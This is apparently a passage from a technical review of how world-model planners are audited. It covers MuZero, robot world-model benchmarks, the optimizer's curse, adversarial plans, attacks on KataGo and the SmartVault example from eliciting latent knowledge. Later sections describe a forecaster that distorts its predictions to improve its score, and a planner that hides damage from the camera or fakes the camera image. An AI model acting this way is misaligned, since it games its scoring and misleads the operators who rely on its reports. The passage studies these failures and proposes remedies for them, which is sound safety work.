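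The errors also limited what search could achieve. In the test with random rollouts described earlier, He and colleagues also tried "free search", in which every move has the same prior and only the model guides the choice. Free search worked to some extent in CartPole, though much less well than with a perfect model. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

The prior therefore seems to save time by directing the search to promising moves, and also to keep the search where the model's predictions are accurate. The researchers checked the second effect in CartPole after 2,000 training steps. Simulated paths had smaller value errors when the search used the learned prior than when it treated all moves equally.

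Moves with a low prior usually get few visits, and their predicted rewards also tend to be the least accurate. This helps MuZero play well but makes its scores harder to audit. An explanation that MuZero rejected an unlikely move because the simulation went badly may rest on an inaccurate simulation. An auditor can treat a low logged prior as a warning but can't use it to correct the score, because He and colleagues measured average errors at each rank, and an individual unlikely move may have an accurate score. Extra training on the same behaviour doesn't fix the problem, because a system that rarely takes an action collects few examples of its results.

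The findings come from three small environments, and He and colleagues warn against applying them directly to other kinds of world models. For instance, a model that also predicts images gets more information from each recorded step and may generalise better.

### Small changes to an action

Gaggar and colleagues test a model's response to an action directly. They take a recorded action, change it slightly, and run both versions in a simulator from an identical starting state. The difference between the two real results is Δ. They do the same in the world model, using a probe to turn latent states into positions, and call the predicted difference Δ̂. The *action perturbation* metric, or AP, is

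‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. Suppose steering slightly to the left moves a robot's later position by 20 centimetres. A model that predicts 15 centimetres in the same direction has an AP of 0.25, and one that predicts no change has an AP of 1. A model that predicts 50 centimetres has an AP of 1.5, so assuming that the change had no effect would have been more accurate.

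The metric compares differences, so it ignores errors that affect both versions equally. A model that always places the robot 30 centimetres too far forward can still have a perfect AP of 0. This is useful for studying choices, because an error that shifts every candidate by the same amount often leaves their ranking unchanged. The overall AP weights each test by the size of its true effect, so it equals the total error divided by the total true change.

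The researchers retrained only the dynamics part of TD-MPC2, the robot planner described earlier, on three sets of 100,000 interactions each. One set came from an expert policy doing the task, and another from the same expert with random noise added to its actions. For the remaining set, the arm covered the workspace in an even grid. The tests used two simulated tasks, pushing a cube to a target and inserting a peg into the side of a box. These are the AP results for small changes to the first action, measured 1, 5 and 10 steps later:

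| Training data | Push: 1 | 5 | 10 | Peg: 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.39 | 2.23 |
| Expert with noise | 1.31 | 0.62 | 1.31 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1.43 |
| Even grid | 1.42 | 2.28 | 3.65 | 0.98 | 1.53 | 1.98 |
| Perfect predictions, same probe | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Gaggar and colleagues report that adding noise improved the prediction of action effects by about 16% for Push and 48% for Peg. Those figures match their results for larger changes to the action. For changes of the paper's standard size, which the table uses, the five-step improvements are 14% and 46%.

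Adding noise is an easy way to improve coverage, because the training data then includes what happens slightly to either side of the expert's actions. But it didn't always help. In the pushing task, the model trained with noise was worse than the expert-trained one after both one step and ten. The researchers suspect that at one step it overestimated the effects of small changes. On Peg, both models did worse after ten steps than a model that ignored the change.

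The grid data had the widest coverage of positions and generally gave the worst results. Gaggar and colleagues think 100,000 interactions were too few when spread so thinly. Coverage therefore has to be dense near the actions the planner compares.

The last row of the table shows how much of the AP could come from the probe. Even if the world model had predicted every latent state perfectly, the probe's errors would have produced an AP of 0.37 for Push after five steps. An auditor who reports only the 0.62 would attribute some of the probe's errors to the world model.

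This was a small experiment with two tasks and one type of world model. Its 34,400 altered actions per task all came from the same 50 recorded trajectories, so they aren't independent tests. The researchers also leave open how closely AP relates to good planning. The method needs exact resets and covers only slight changes to one action. The loading bay is a different route, and a model could predict the effect of steering two degrees to the left very well and still be wrong about the bay.

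### Actions borrowed from another task

*WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests larger changes as well as small ones. It runs more than 18,000 tests on six openly available world models for robot arms, and three conventional simulators supply the correct results. Each model receives a starting image and a series of commands, and generates a video of what follows. The tests check whether the simulated arm moves as commanded, and whether objects then respond to the movement the arm has made.

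For small changes, the researchers run an original action sequence, a slightly altered version and a more strongly altered one. They measure how much each alteration changes the video and divide the smaller difference by the larger. If the correct videos differ from the original by 10 and 40 units, the correct ratio is 0.25. A model whose videos differ by 20 and 40 units has a ratio of 0.5 and scores (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.25), or 67 out of 100.

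This score can be high even when a model hardly responds to either alteration. For example, a model whose videos changed by 0.1 and 0.4 units would score 100. Co and colleagues chose ratios because the models differ too much in image quality for raw numbers to be comparable. They use separate tests to measure whether the arm moves correctly.

A block-stacking task shows how a weak response can inflate a score. The researchers increased the size of an alteration until the task failed and kept failing, which happened at 0.05 in the simulator. One world model, LingBot-VA, continued to show success until 0.374, and another, Cosmos-3-Nano, until 1.78, about 36 times the simulator's threshold. A planner that used either model would have given good scores to actions that fail. This single example doesn't show how common such large gaps are.

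For large changes, the researchers took commands recorded in one task and replayed them in the scene of another. For example, the arm might make the movements for handing over a microphone in a scene set up for something else. A score of 100 means the simulated arm's motion matched the correct motion exactly. The six models scored between 46 and 64 in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, and between 77 and 83 in ManiSkill, which has fewer tasks and a single arm. In RoboTwin, all six models tended to be less accurate when the borrowed movements were less like those normally seen in the scene. The average rank correlation was −0.43, a clear but far from perfect relationship.

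This resembles the result for MuZero, though the models are of a very different kind. Another test gave a similar result: the models reproduced the actions of fully trained policies 11 to 16 points better than those of half-trained ones. Fully trained policies presumably behave more like the demonstrations the models learned from.

The most worrying errors for a planner involved contact. Co and colleagues constructed scenes in which the simulator confirmed that the arm would not touch a given object, and checked whether the object stayed still in the generated video. The models passed 75% of the tests with an added distracting object and 55% of those with an object close to the arm's path. They passed only 39% when the arm appeared to be making contact but the researchers had removed the command that would produce it. The models seem to have learned that objects move when an arm gets that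 close, whatever the commands are. *PrimeSim* (2026), which introduces a newer world model, describes a related failure in which the robot doesn't move as instructed but the scene reacts as though it had.

An auditor can't rely on a language model to spot these errors. Co and colleagues used one to evaluate 500 videos of unfamiliar actions. It labeled the arm as having followed its commands in 92% of them, while human judges did so in 42%. The researchers' own motion measure agreed much better with the human ratings.

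Training world models on a wider range of actions reduces their errors. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six world models on 1,750 action sequences in RoboTwin. All six did worse on actions that differed from expert demonstrations, including random but feasible movements and actions chosen by learned policies. Adding such actions to the training data lowered Motus's error from 0.071 to 0.037 and DreamDojo's from 0.031 to 0.024. The measure combines errors in the arm's position and rotation with a penalty for broken images. The two papers share several authors and four of their six models, so they are not fully independent evidence.

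All of these tests are stricter than the "action-robust" level of the ladder described earlier, which the driving models passed by doing better than chance. They all take place in simulators. Co and colleagues name tests with real robots as future work, and Holland's problem will apply to those.

### When the forecast decides the action

The errors described so far are unintentional. But if a forecaster is rewarded for accuracy and its forecasts also determine which action the system takes, it can increase its reward by making false forecasts about the rejected actions.

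This incentive arises when forecasts are graded after they have influenced the choice of action. For instance, an operator might pay a supplier based on how accurate its scores are in the warehouse, or use reinforcement learning to reward a predictor for being right about the routes the robot takes. Training a world model on a fixed set of recordings doesn't create this incentive, because the model's predictions don't affect which recordings it is tested on.

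Suppose the robot has a 60% chance of arriving on time by the main aisle and a 5% chance by the route behind the racks. It takes the route with the better forecast, and the predictor gets a Brier score, the squared error introduced earlier, for that route only. An honest predictor sends the robot down the aisle and has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If the predictor instead gives the aisle a 1% chance, the robot goes behind the racks, where it will almost certainly be late, and the false forecast for the aisle is never scored. The expected Brier score is then 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, which is much better.

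The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster who can't influence events gets the best expected score by being honest. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that this guarantee fails here because the decision maker takes one action and so can sample only one of the forecast distributions.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives an example with several experts. A manager will hire whichever of two developers has the better chance of finishing a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B, and the manager pays experts for improving the forecast of the developer who gets the job. One expert believes the correct figures are 70% for A and 80% for B. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B, whose forecast needed no improvement, and the expert earns nothing.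 The expert can instead push B's forecast below 70%, so that the manager hires A, the worse developer, and pays the expert for correcting A's forecast.

### Random choices restore honesty

The remedy is to give every action some chance of being taken and to divide each score by that chance. If d is the probability of taking action a, and s is the ordinary score for the forecast about a, the forecaster receives

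s / d

The forecaster receives s / d with probability d, so the action contributes d × s / d = s to the expected score. The same holds for every action, so the expected score is always the sum of the ordinary scores for all actions. The forecaster can still influence which action is likely, but can't gain by it.

In the robot example, suppose the robot takes the route with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other route 1% of the time. Honest forecasts give an expected total of 0.24 + 0.05, or 0.29. If the predictor instead gives the aisle a 1% chance of being on time, the robot will usually go behind the racks, but it will occasionally take the aisle, and the error is then multiplied by 100. This raises the expected total to about 0.64. Lower Brier scores are better, so the predictor now scores better with honest forecasts than with the false one.

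Importance weighting uses the same factor of 1/d, and both methods need coverage. Chen, Kash and colleagues proved that no way of scoring can make honesty the uniquely best policy for every possible belief unless every action has a chance above zero of being taken. If an action will never be taken, two forecasters who disagree only about that action will see the same results, so no payment based on those results can reward each of them for reporting a different belief.

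The chance of taking an action can be as small as the decision maker likes, but the smaller it is, the larger the possible payments. According to Chen, Kash and colleagues, the smallest chance a decision maker can afford is the largest ordinary payment for that action divided by the budget. If the largest ordinary payment is €10 and the budget is €1,000, every action must have at least a 1% chance of being taken. Lowering that to 0.01% requires a budget of €100,000. When training a predictor, a large payment corresponds to a rare, very large correction, which would tend to make learning unstable.

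When some actions are dangerous, the harm from trying them matters more than the money lost. With a 1% chance for each rejected route, the robot would drive into the loading bay about 100 times in 10,000 trips, including on mornings when it predicts a collision. If half of those trips ended in a collision, keeping the scores honest would have caused 50 collisions. Secretly cancelling the dangerous trips wouldn't work either. Once the predictor's rewards reflect the cancellations, the robot has no real chance of taking the bay route, and false forecasts about it go unpenalized again. Chen, Kash and colleagues concede that a commitment to sometimes take a rejected option isn't credible even in hiring, since managers prefer the faster developer.

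An operator could ban the most dangerous actions and randomise over the rest. Forecasts for the banned actions would then not affect the choice, so the system would have no reason to distort them, but it would also get no reward for making them accurate. Alternatively, the operator could randomise over all actions in a test hall with foam obstacles. This would reward honest forecasts about the hall, but an auditor would still have to show that they carry over to the warehouse.

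### Honest choices without honest scores

If the operator needs only the right choice, randomising is unnecessary. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalised the problem in 2010. Chen, Kash and colleagues credit them with showing that a single expert can be given a reason to reveal the best action even when the decision maker always takes it. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies a similar arrangement, in which the expert recommends one action and predicts only that action's outcome.

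A simple way to get an honest recommendation from an expert is to give the expert a fixed share of the real reward. A predictor rewarded this way does best when the robot takes the best route, but its scores for the other routes only have to be lower than the best route's score. It could give the loading bay −30, −115 or −1,000, and the robot would still take the main aisle and the predictor would still get the same reward. The rejected routes' scores would be meaningless even though the robot chose correctly, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use them to explain the choice.

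These payments are also designed for a forecaster who has no other stake in the decision. A supplier that sells loading-bay sensors, for example, might want the robot to use the bay. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for forecasters with such a stake.

Competition between predictors might make them score rejected actions honestly without random choices. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers two or more predictors with zero-sum scores, where one gains only what another loses. If two predictors have the same information, neither benefits from steering the robot towards an easily predicted route, because its rival will predict that route equally well. The paper proves that, under one decision rule that seeks out actions on which the predictors disagree, honesty about every action is strictly the best policy, even though the decision maker never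 randomises.

That rule has its own drawback. Under the paper's two milder rules, a little noise in a forecast still leads to an action close to the best one, but this rule doesn't guarantee that. If two world models are both slightly wrong about the loading bay, a small disagreement between them could be enough to send the robot in.

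## How search selects the model's mistakes

Even a predictor with no incentive to distort its scores can mislead the robot. Suppose the robot compares ten routes that would all really score −20, and its predictions contain random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. No single route's score is biased, but the robot takes the route with the highest score, which is usually one with a large positive error. Over many mornings, the chosen routes' predicted scores will average about −15.4, although their real scores are all −20.

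Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about decision analysis in general, but their argument applies to any system that picks the best of several imperfect estimates.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best option. On average, the winner's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and it is higher whenever estimation errors sometimes change which option wins. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, which on average equals the best option's true value. That true value is at least as high as the winner's.

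The size of the bias depends on the number of options. Take n equally good options whose errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Let F(x) be the probability that a single error is below x, and f(x) the height of the bell curve at x. All n errors are below x with probability F(x)ⁿ, so the average of the largest error is

∫ x · n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(x) dx

This comes to 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for 100. We can roughly check the figure for ten without the integral. F(1.50) is about 0.933, and 0.933¹⁰ is about one half, so the largest of ten errors is about as likely to be above 1.50 as below it.

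The bias is smaller when the options really differ, because a lucky error is then less likely to change the winner. Smith and Winkler calculated this for three options with equal gaps between their true values, but a mistake in their simulation made the biases too small. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) gives these figures, in units of the error's standard deviation:

| Gap between options | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of picking the best |
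|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a gap of 1, the original paper gave the figure as 0.22 instead of 0.54. With errors of a few points, the curse hardly affects the comparison between the main aisle and the loading bay, whose scores are 97 points apart. It matters more when comparing the main aisle with the route behind the racks, whose scores are 6 points apart.

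Errors that all options share don't cause the optimizer's curse, because they don't change which option scores highest. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each equally likely to look too good or too bad by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option looks too good 75% of the time. If the errors always match, this happens only 50% of the time, and the estimate for the chosen option is right on average.

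An auditor who compares the scores of executed plans with their results should therefore expect the results to be lower, even if the world model is unbiased. The scores of rejected plans are too low on average. With ten equal options, the winner's score is too high by an average of 1.54, so the other nine are too low by an average of 0.17.

### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and combine it with what one would have expected before seeing it. The decision maker states how the true values of such options usually vary (the *prior*) and how large the errors are, works out the expected true value of each option given its score, and picks the highest. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, and the errors are independent, the corrected score is

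μ + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (score − μ)

where μ is the average true value of such options, τ is the standard deviation of the true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose routes through the warehouse really score −20 on average, with τ = 4 and σ = 3. The fraction is 16/25, so a score of −14 becomes −16.2. If all routes were equally good, τ would be 0 and every score would become −20.

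If σ is the same for every route, the correction changes the scores but not their order. If some routes are harder to predict than others, the correction can change which route the robot should choose. A little-used route with a score of −14 and σ = 6 drops to −18.2, while a familiar route with a score of −16 and σ = 2 drops only to −16.8, so the robot should take the familiar one.

To apply the correction, an auditor needs μ, τ, the σ of each candidate, and some idea of whether the errors are shared. Ben-Haim asks where these numbers are supposed to come from. An auditor can estimate some of them from the recorded scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the true values have a standard deviation of 4, because 25 − 9 = 16. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that Smith and Winkler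 used a *hierarchical* Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from the data in this way.

The size of the errors is harder to find. The auditor can't estimate it from winning plans alone, because selection has already distorted their errors. The auditor needs to execute randomly chosen candidates, which usually requires an environment that can be reset. A wrong prior also leaves some of the bias in place. If the auditor used τ = 8 in the example above, the score would move from −14 to −14.7, only a third of the necessary correction.

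The auditor could also rescore the winner with a second world model that wasn't used to choose it. If the second model is unbiased and its errors are independent of the first model's, the new score is right on average. But two models trained on the same recordings will probably share many errors.

### Searching for errors

The formula assumes a fixed list of options and errors of a known size, but a planner that uses the cross-entropy method draws each new batch of plans around the best ones from the previous batch. If those plans scored well because the world model is wrong about them, the next batch will contain more plans of the same kind. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, a 2026 paper that introduces the LEAP planner, describes how repeated optimisation concentrates on sequences where the model's error is favourable, even if such errors are rare in the training data.

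The average error of a world model is a poor guide to how well a planner will do with it. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the planner's loss depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers. In a simple version of the argument, suppose no predicted cost is wrong by more than 0.1. The chosen plan's true cost is then at most 0.1 above its predicted cost. That predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's predicted cost, which is at most 0.1 above the best plan's true cost. The chosen plan's true cost is therefore at most 0.2 above the best plan's. Underestimates of cost are the dangerous errors, since the planner won't choose a bad plan whose cost it overestimates.

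### Plans that succeed only in the model

Tian, Wen and Li measured this effect in released world models. They compare planning to a well-known attack on image classifiers, in which a program adjusts an image until the classifier assigns a high probability to the wrong label. In their example, the classifier labels a mosaic of coloured blocks "tabby cat" with a probability of 0.99. A planner similarly adjusts actions until the world model predicts success. When the model predicts that a plan will reach the goal, they call the plan *adversarial* if it fails when executed and *genuine* if it succeeds.

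Their main tests used DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems, and LeWM on 200 problems each in TwoRoom and Cube. TwoRoom, like Wall, involves steering through a door, and in Cube a robot arm moves a cube. The planner was the released version of the cross-entropy method, with its usual 30 rounds. The researchers executed the current plan after every round, rather than only the final plan as the system normally would. Each time, they ran it in the simulator from the original starting point and compared the final state with the goal.

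On Wall, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout. Success rates fell only slightly on the other tasks, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom. On all three tasks, the search lowered the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200, while the true cost reached its minimum early and then rose.

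The *adversarial rate* measures this as the share of problems solved in at least one round that the final plan fails to solve. On Wall, DINO-WM's planner solved 122 problems in at least one round, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the rate ranged from 0% to 68%. It was 14% or more in seven combinations and 8% or less in the other six.

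One weakness of the rate is that a plan that ends close to the border between success and failure could cross it by chance in any round. Tian and colleagues point out that whenever they could compare a failed final plan with an earlier successful one, the failed plan had the lower predicted cost. But predicted cost tends to fall with every round anyway, so the rise in true cost is better evidence that the search was making the plans worse.

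### Why the log doesn't reveal the failures

Tian and colleagues tested whether an auditor could recognise an adversarial plan from the record of the simulation. They tried several warning scores and measured each by its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

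| Warning score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted final state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

These scores use only the predicted states, which the planner has already selected for looking like the goal. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image. Scoring the actions instead helped slightly on Wall, where two scores based on unusually large actions reached 0.61 and 0.63, but not on Cube, where the best reached 0.56.

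Limiting every action to the range of the training data didn't solve the problem either. It lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube the rate stayed at 16%, because only 3% of the actions had been outside the range. The remaining adversarial plans consisted of ordinary actions in sequences that the model mispredicted.

An auditor with only the logs therefore cannot easily tell whether a low predicted cost is genuine. If the environment can be reset, the auditor can execute the plans. Tian and colleagues suggest that about 50 problems are enough for a first estimate of the adversarial rate. *PhyLatent* (2026) describes a way to inspect individual decisions in LeWM's failures on Cube. The researchers restored the simulator to the moment of the decision, executed candidates that the planner had evaluated, encoded the resulting images, and compared the cost of the real outcome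 with the predicted cost.

A plan that scores well can fail even when the model's predictions are perfect. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) replaced a learned predictor with a perfect one on TwoRoom, and success fell slightly. With the learned predictions, the planner solved 11 of 16 problems that it failed with perfect ones. Where the planner got stuck, moving towards the goal at first increased the latent distance to the goal image, so staying put scored better. The paper suggests that prediction errors sometimes hid this increase and let the planner move on.

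### The mislabelled positions behind Wall

Tian and colleagues traced most of the failures on Wall to the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates and predicted that an action moves the agent half as far as it really does. The planner then found actions that appeared to reach the goal in the model but were too large in reality.

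Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised its success rate from 0.39 to 0.82 and lowered its adversarial rate to 5%. Fine-tuning on the original positions made little difference, so the improvement came from the correction.

The model's error on held-out data had looked normal because that data contained the same mistake. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out that even with correct labels, such a test covers recorded futures, while a planner needs to correctly rank actions that nobody recorded. An auditor with access to the training data could have found this fault easily by checking that positions and images agree. But the fault can't explain the adversarial plans on Cube, which comes from other data.

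### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues propose a remedy that compares a plan's actions with its predicted states. If the actions tell the robot to drive forward 3 metres but the predicted states look like a movement of 1 metre, something is wrong, and one can see this without executing the plan.

The researchers trained a small network to look at two consecutive latent states from real recordings and work out which actions connected them. During planning, the network does the same for the predicted states, and the software compares its answer with the planned actions. The mismatch r is the squared difference, averaged over the plan. In this *round-trip check*, the planner minimises

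predicted cost + λ × r

instead of the predicted cost alone. The weight λ adjusts itself to the spread of costs and mismatches among the current candidates, so their units don't matter.

Suppose an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 0.10 and a mismatch of 0.4, and a genuine plan has a predicted cost of 0.15 and a mismatch of 0.1. With λ = 0.2, their totals are 0.18 and 0.17, so the genuine plan wins. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.14 and 0.16, so the adversarial plan wins. The check only has to add more to an adversarial plan's cost than the model's error took off, which it can do without reliably recognising such plans.

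The network reads actions back from two states, and the world models in this study predict one state for every five actions. Moving forward for two steps and then standing still for three can lead to the same place as standing still first and moving at the end, so the two states determine the sum of the five actions but not each action. The check therefore compares only sums. On TwoRoom, the network predicted the sum with an R² of 0.96, while a network that predicted the individual actions reached −0.04, no better than guessing the average.

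These are the success rates of the final plans with and without the check:

| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate without check | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
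| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
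| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check helped all seven planners with high adversarial rates but lowered success for five of the other six, so an operator should measure a planner's adversarial rate before adding the check. It helped little on Reacher, where the actions are forces on the joints of an arm and their sum is less informative about the resulting movement. It added only 0.2% to 3.1% to the planning time in the two cases the researchers timed.

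Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from one round on Wall and measured how much of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. Without the check, 85% carried over in round 10 and 44% in round 20, so by then the search was choosing mostly on the basis of the model's errors. With the check, 80% carried over in round 20.

Once the mismatch is part of the cost, the planner searches for plans that satisfy both networks. On Wall, doubling the search to 60 rounds lowered success with the check from 0.76 to 0.65. This is consistent with the search starting to exploit the check as well, though the longer search did no harm on Cube. An auditor who wants an independent test should therefore use a network that the planner didn't optimise against.

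### Other remedies

An older method trains several world models and penalizes plans on which they disagree. If three models score a route at −17, −18 and −19, the planner uses a number close to −18. If they score it at −5, −15 and −34, the average is also −18, but the planner subtracts a penalty for the disagreement. Tian and colleagues tried this on Wall with the released predictor and four retrained ones. Success rose from 0.39 to 0.61, compared with 0.76 for the round-trip check. An *ensemble* can find errors that differ between models, but models trained on the same wrong positions tend to make the same mistake.

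A planner can also penalise plans that look unlike the training data. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, trained a network to remove noise from the same recordings used to train the world model. The size of the network's correction to a plan indicates how unfamiliar the plan is. Penalising large corrections improved planning with two types of search. The penalty depends on states and actions together, which matters because the adversarial plans on Wall and Cube ended in predicted states that looked entirely familiar.

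Starting the search among familiar plans helps only at first. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) trains a model so that the planner's first candidates resemble the actions in its training data, and proves a limit on the model's error for those candidates. Once the planner refits its distribution to the best candidates, the limit no longer applies directly.

Both kinds of penalty make the log harder to interpret. If the robot's software scores an unfamiliar route at −40, the score could reflect a predicted delay or a penalty for not knowing the route. An operator should record the two parts separately, since only the delay is a prediction about the world.

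The round-trip check most closely resembles an earlier method called ACID, which also infers actions from predicted states but compares each action separately. According to Tian and colleagues, ACID's developers reported improvements on four world models. The two methods have the same target if the model predicts a state after every action. When the model predicted one state for every five actions, Tian and colleagues' own version of ACID reached 0.64 on Wall and 0.71 on Cube, compared with 0.76 and 0.79 for the round-trip check.

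*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) changes the training instead, by adding comparisons between actions the system took and actions it didn't. This improved planning with two existing models, including LeWM.

Replanning limits the damage from a bad plan because the robot takes a new image before it goes far wrong. On Wall, the standard procedure with replanning also stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans deteriorate. The first plan solved 54% of the problems and the second brought the total to 88%, almost the same as with the check. On Cube, replanning raised the success rate only from 64% to 70%, and adding the check raised it to 81%.

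A system that replans can therefore have a good success rate even when many of its scores are false. These false scores matter a great deal if an auditor wants to use a single plan's score as an explanation, or if the first few actions can do lasting harm, though they may not matter to the operator of a robot that can turn around.

### Exact rules and a wrong value: KataGo

The problem would remain even with perfect simulation. The Go program KataGo searches a tree much as MuZero does, but it simulates moves with the real rules of the game instead of a learned world model. Only the prior and the value at each position are learned. KataGo plays far above human level, yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to beat it almost every time.

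Researchers trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to anticipate its replies. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. Even amateurs beat the adversary, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which is more search than KataGo needs to beat the best humans.

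For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's predicted chance of winning was over 99%, and it often fell sharply only one move before the capture. More search helped, but even with ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

An opponent found KataGo's errors, while DINO-WM's planner found errors in its own model. The result for an auditor is similar. Every simulated move in KataGo's log was legal and correctly computed, but the score was still wrong.

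KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The updated program beat the original adversary almost every time. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced the type of network that KataGo uses with a *vision transformer*, in case the original design caused the blind spot. They then trained new adversaries against each version:

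| Version under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries were trained differently. The defences did make attacks harder. The December 2023 version lost only 27% of games at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study. Against the version with nine rounds of training, one new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

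Still, every version lost to some variant of the ring attack, although the variants look almost the same to a human player. The December 2023 version also had an unrelated weakness. It repeatedly gave away two stones for no reason and lost 91% of games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes less work than finding a new one. An operator can therefore easily produce a system that passes every test on an auditor's existing list. The results for KataGo suggest that the auditor should run a new search for failures against the version in use and report how much computing time the search used.

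## Outcomes that look good in the simulation and are not

KataGo simulated every move correctly but misjudged the resulting positions. A score can mislead even when all the predictions behind it are accurate, because it may depend on how an outcome looks instead of what happened.

Suppose a camera watches the packing station, and the warehouse robot's software adds 50 points to a plan if the predicted camera image shows an undamaged crate. On the way, the robot drops a crate and dents one side. Turning the crate to hide the dent from the camera before setting it down takes two extra seconds but raises the score by a net 48 points.

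The checks described so far would find nothing wrong, because a rerun reproduces the score and the real image matches the predicted one when the robot carries out the plan. DINO-WM's planner has the same weakness. It scores a plan by how close its predicted outcome is to a goal image, so anything that makes the scene look like the goal counts as success.

### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes the general problem using an imaginary security system.

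The SmartVault is a planner that protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and devices. Its world model, the *predictor*, takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera would record next. People judge how good some of these predicted videos look, and another model learns to predict their judgements. That model's output is the score. The planner searches over many action sequences and carries out the one with the best score.

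Judging plans by their predicted video lets people use plans they can't understand. The best plan might consist of thousands of commands that no one understands, but people can still judge the video. However, another plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would still show the diamond on its pedestal, so the plan would get an excellent score.

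The camera really will show a diamond, so this plan, unlike the adversarial plans on Wall, doesn't depend on a prediction error. A better predictor could make this problem worse, because the planner needs accurate predictions to find ways of faking the camera image.

Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, since a capable enough planner might find a way to fool them all. They would rather use what the predictor has already computed. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to account for the picture in front of the camera, so its latent state should contain some information about the theft. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training a system to report such information.

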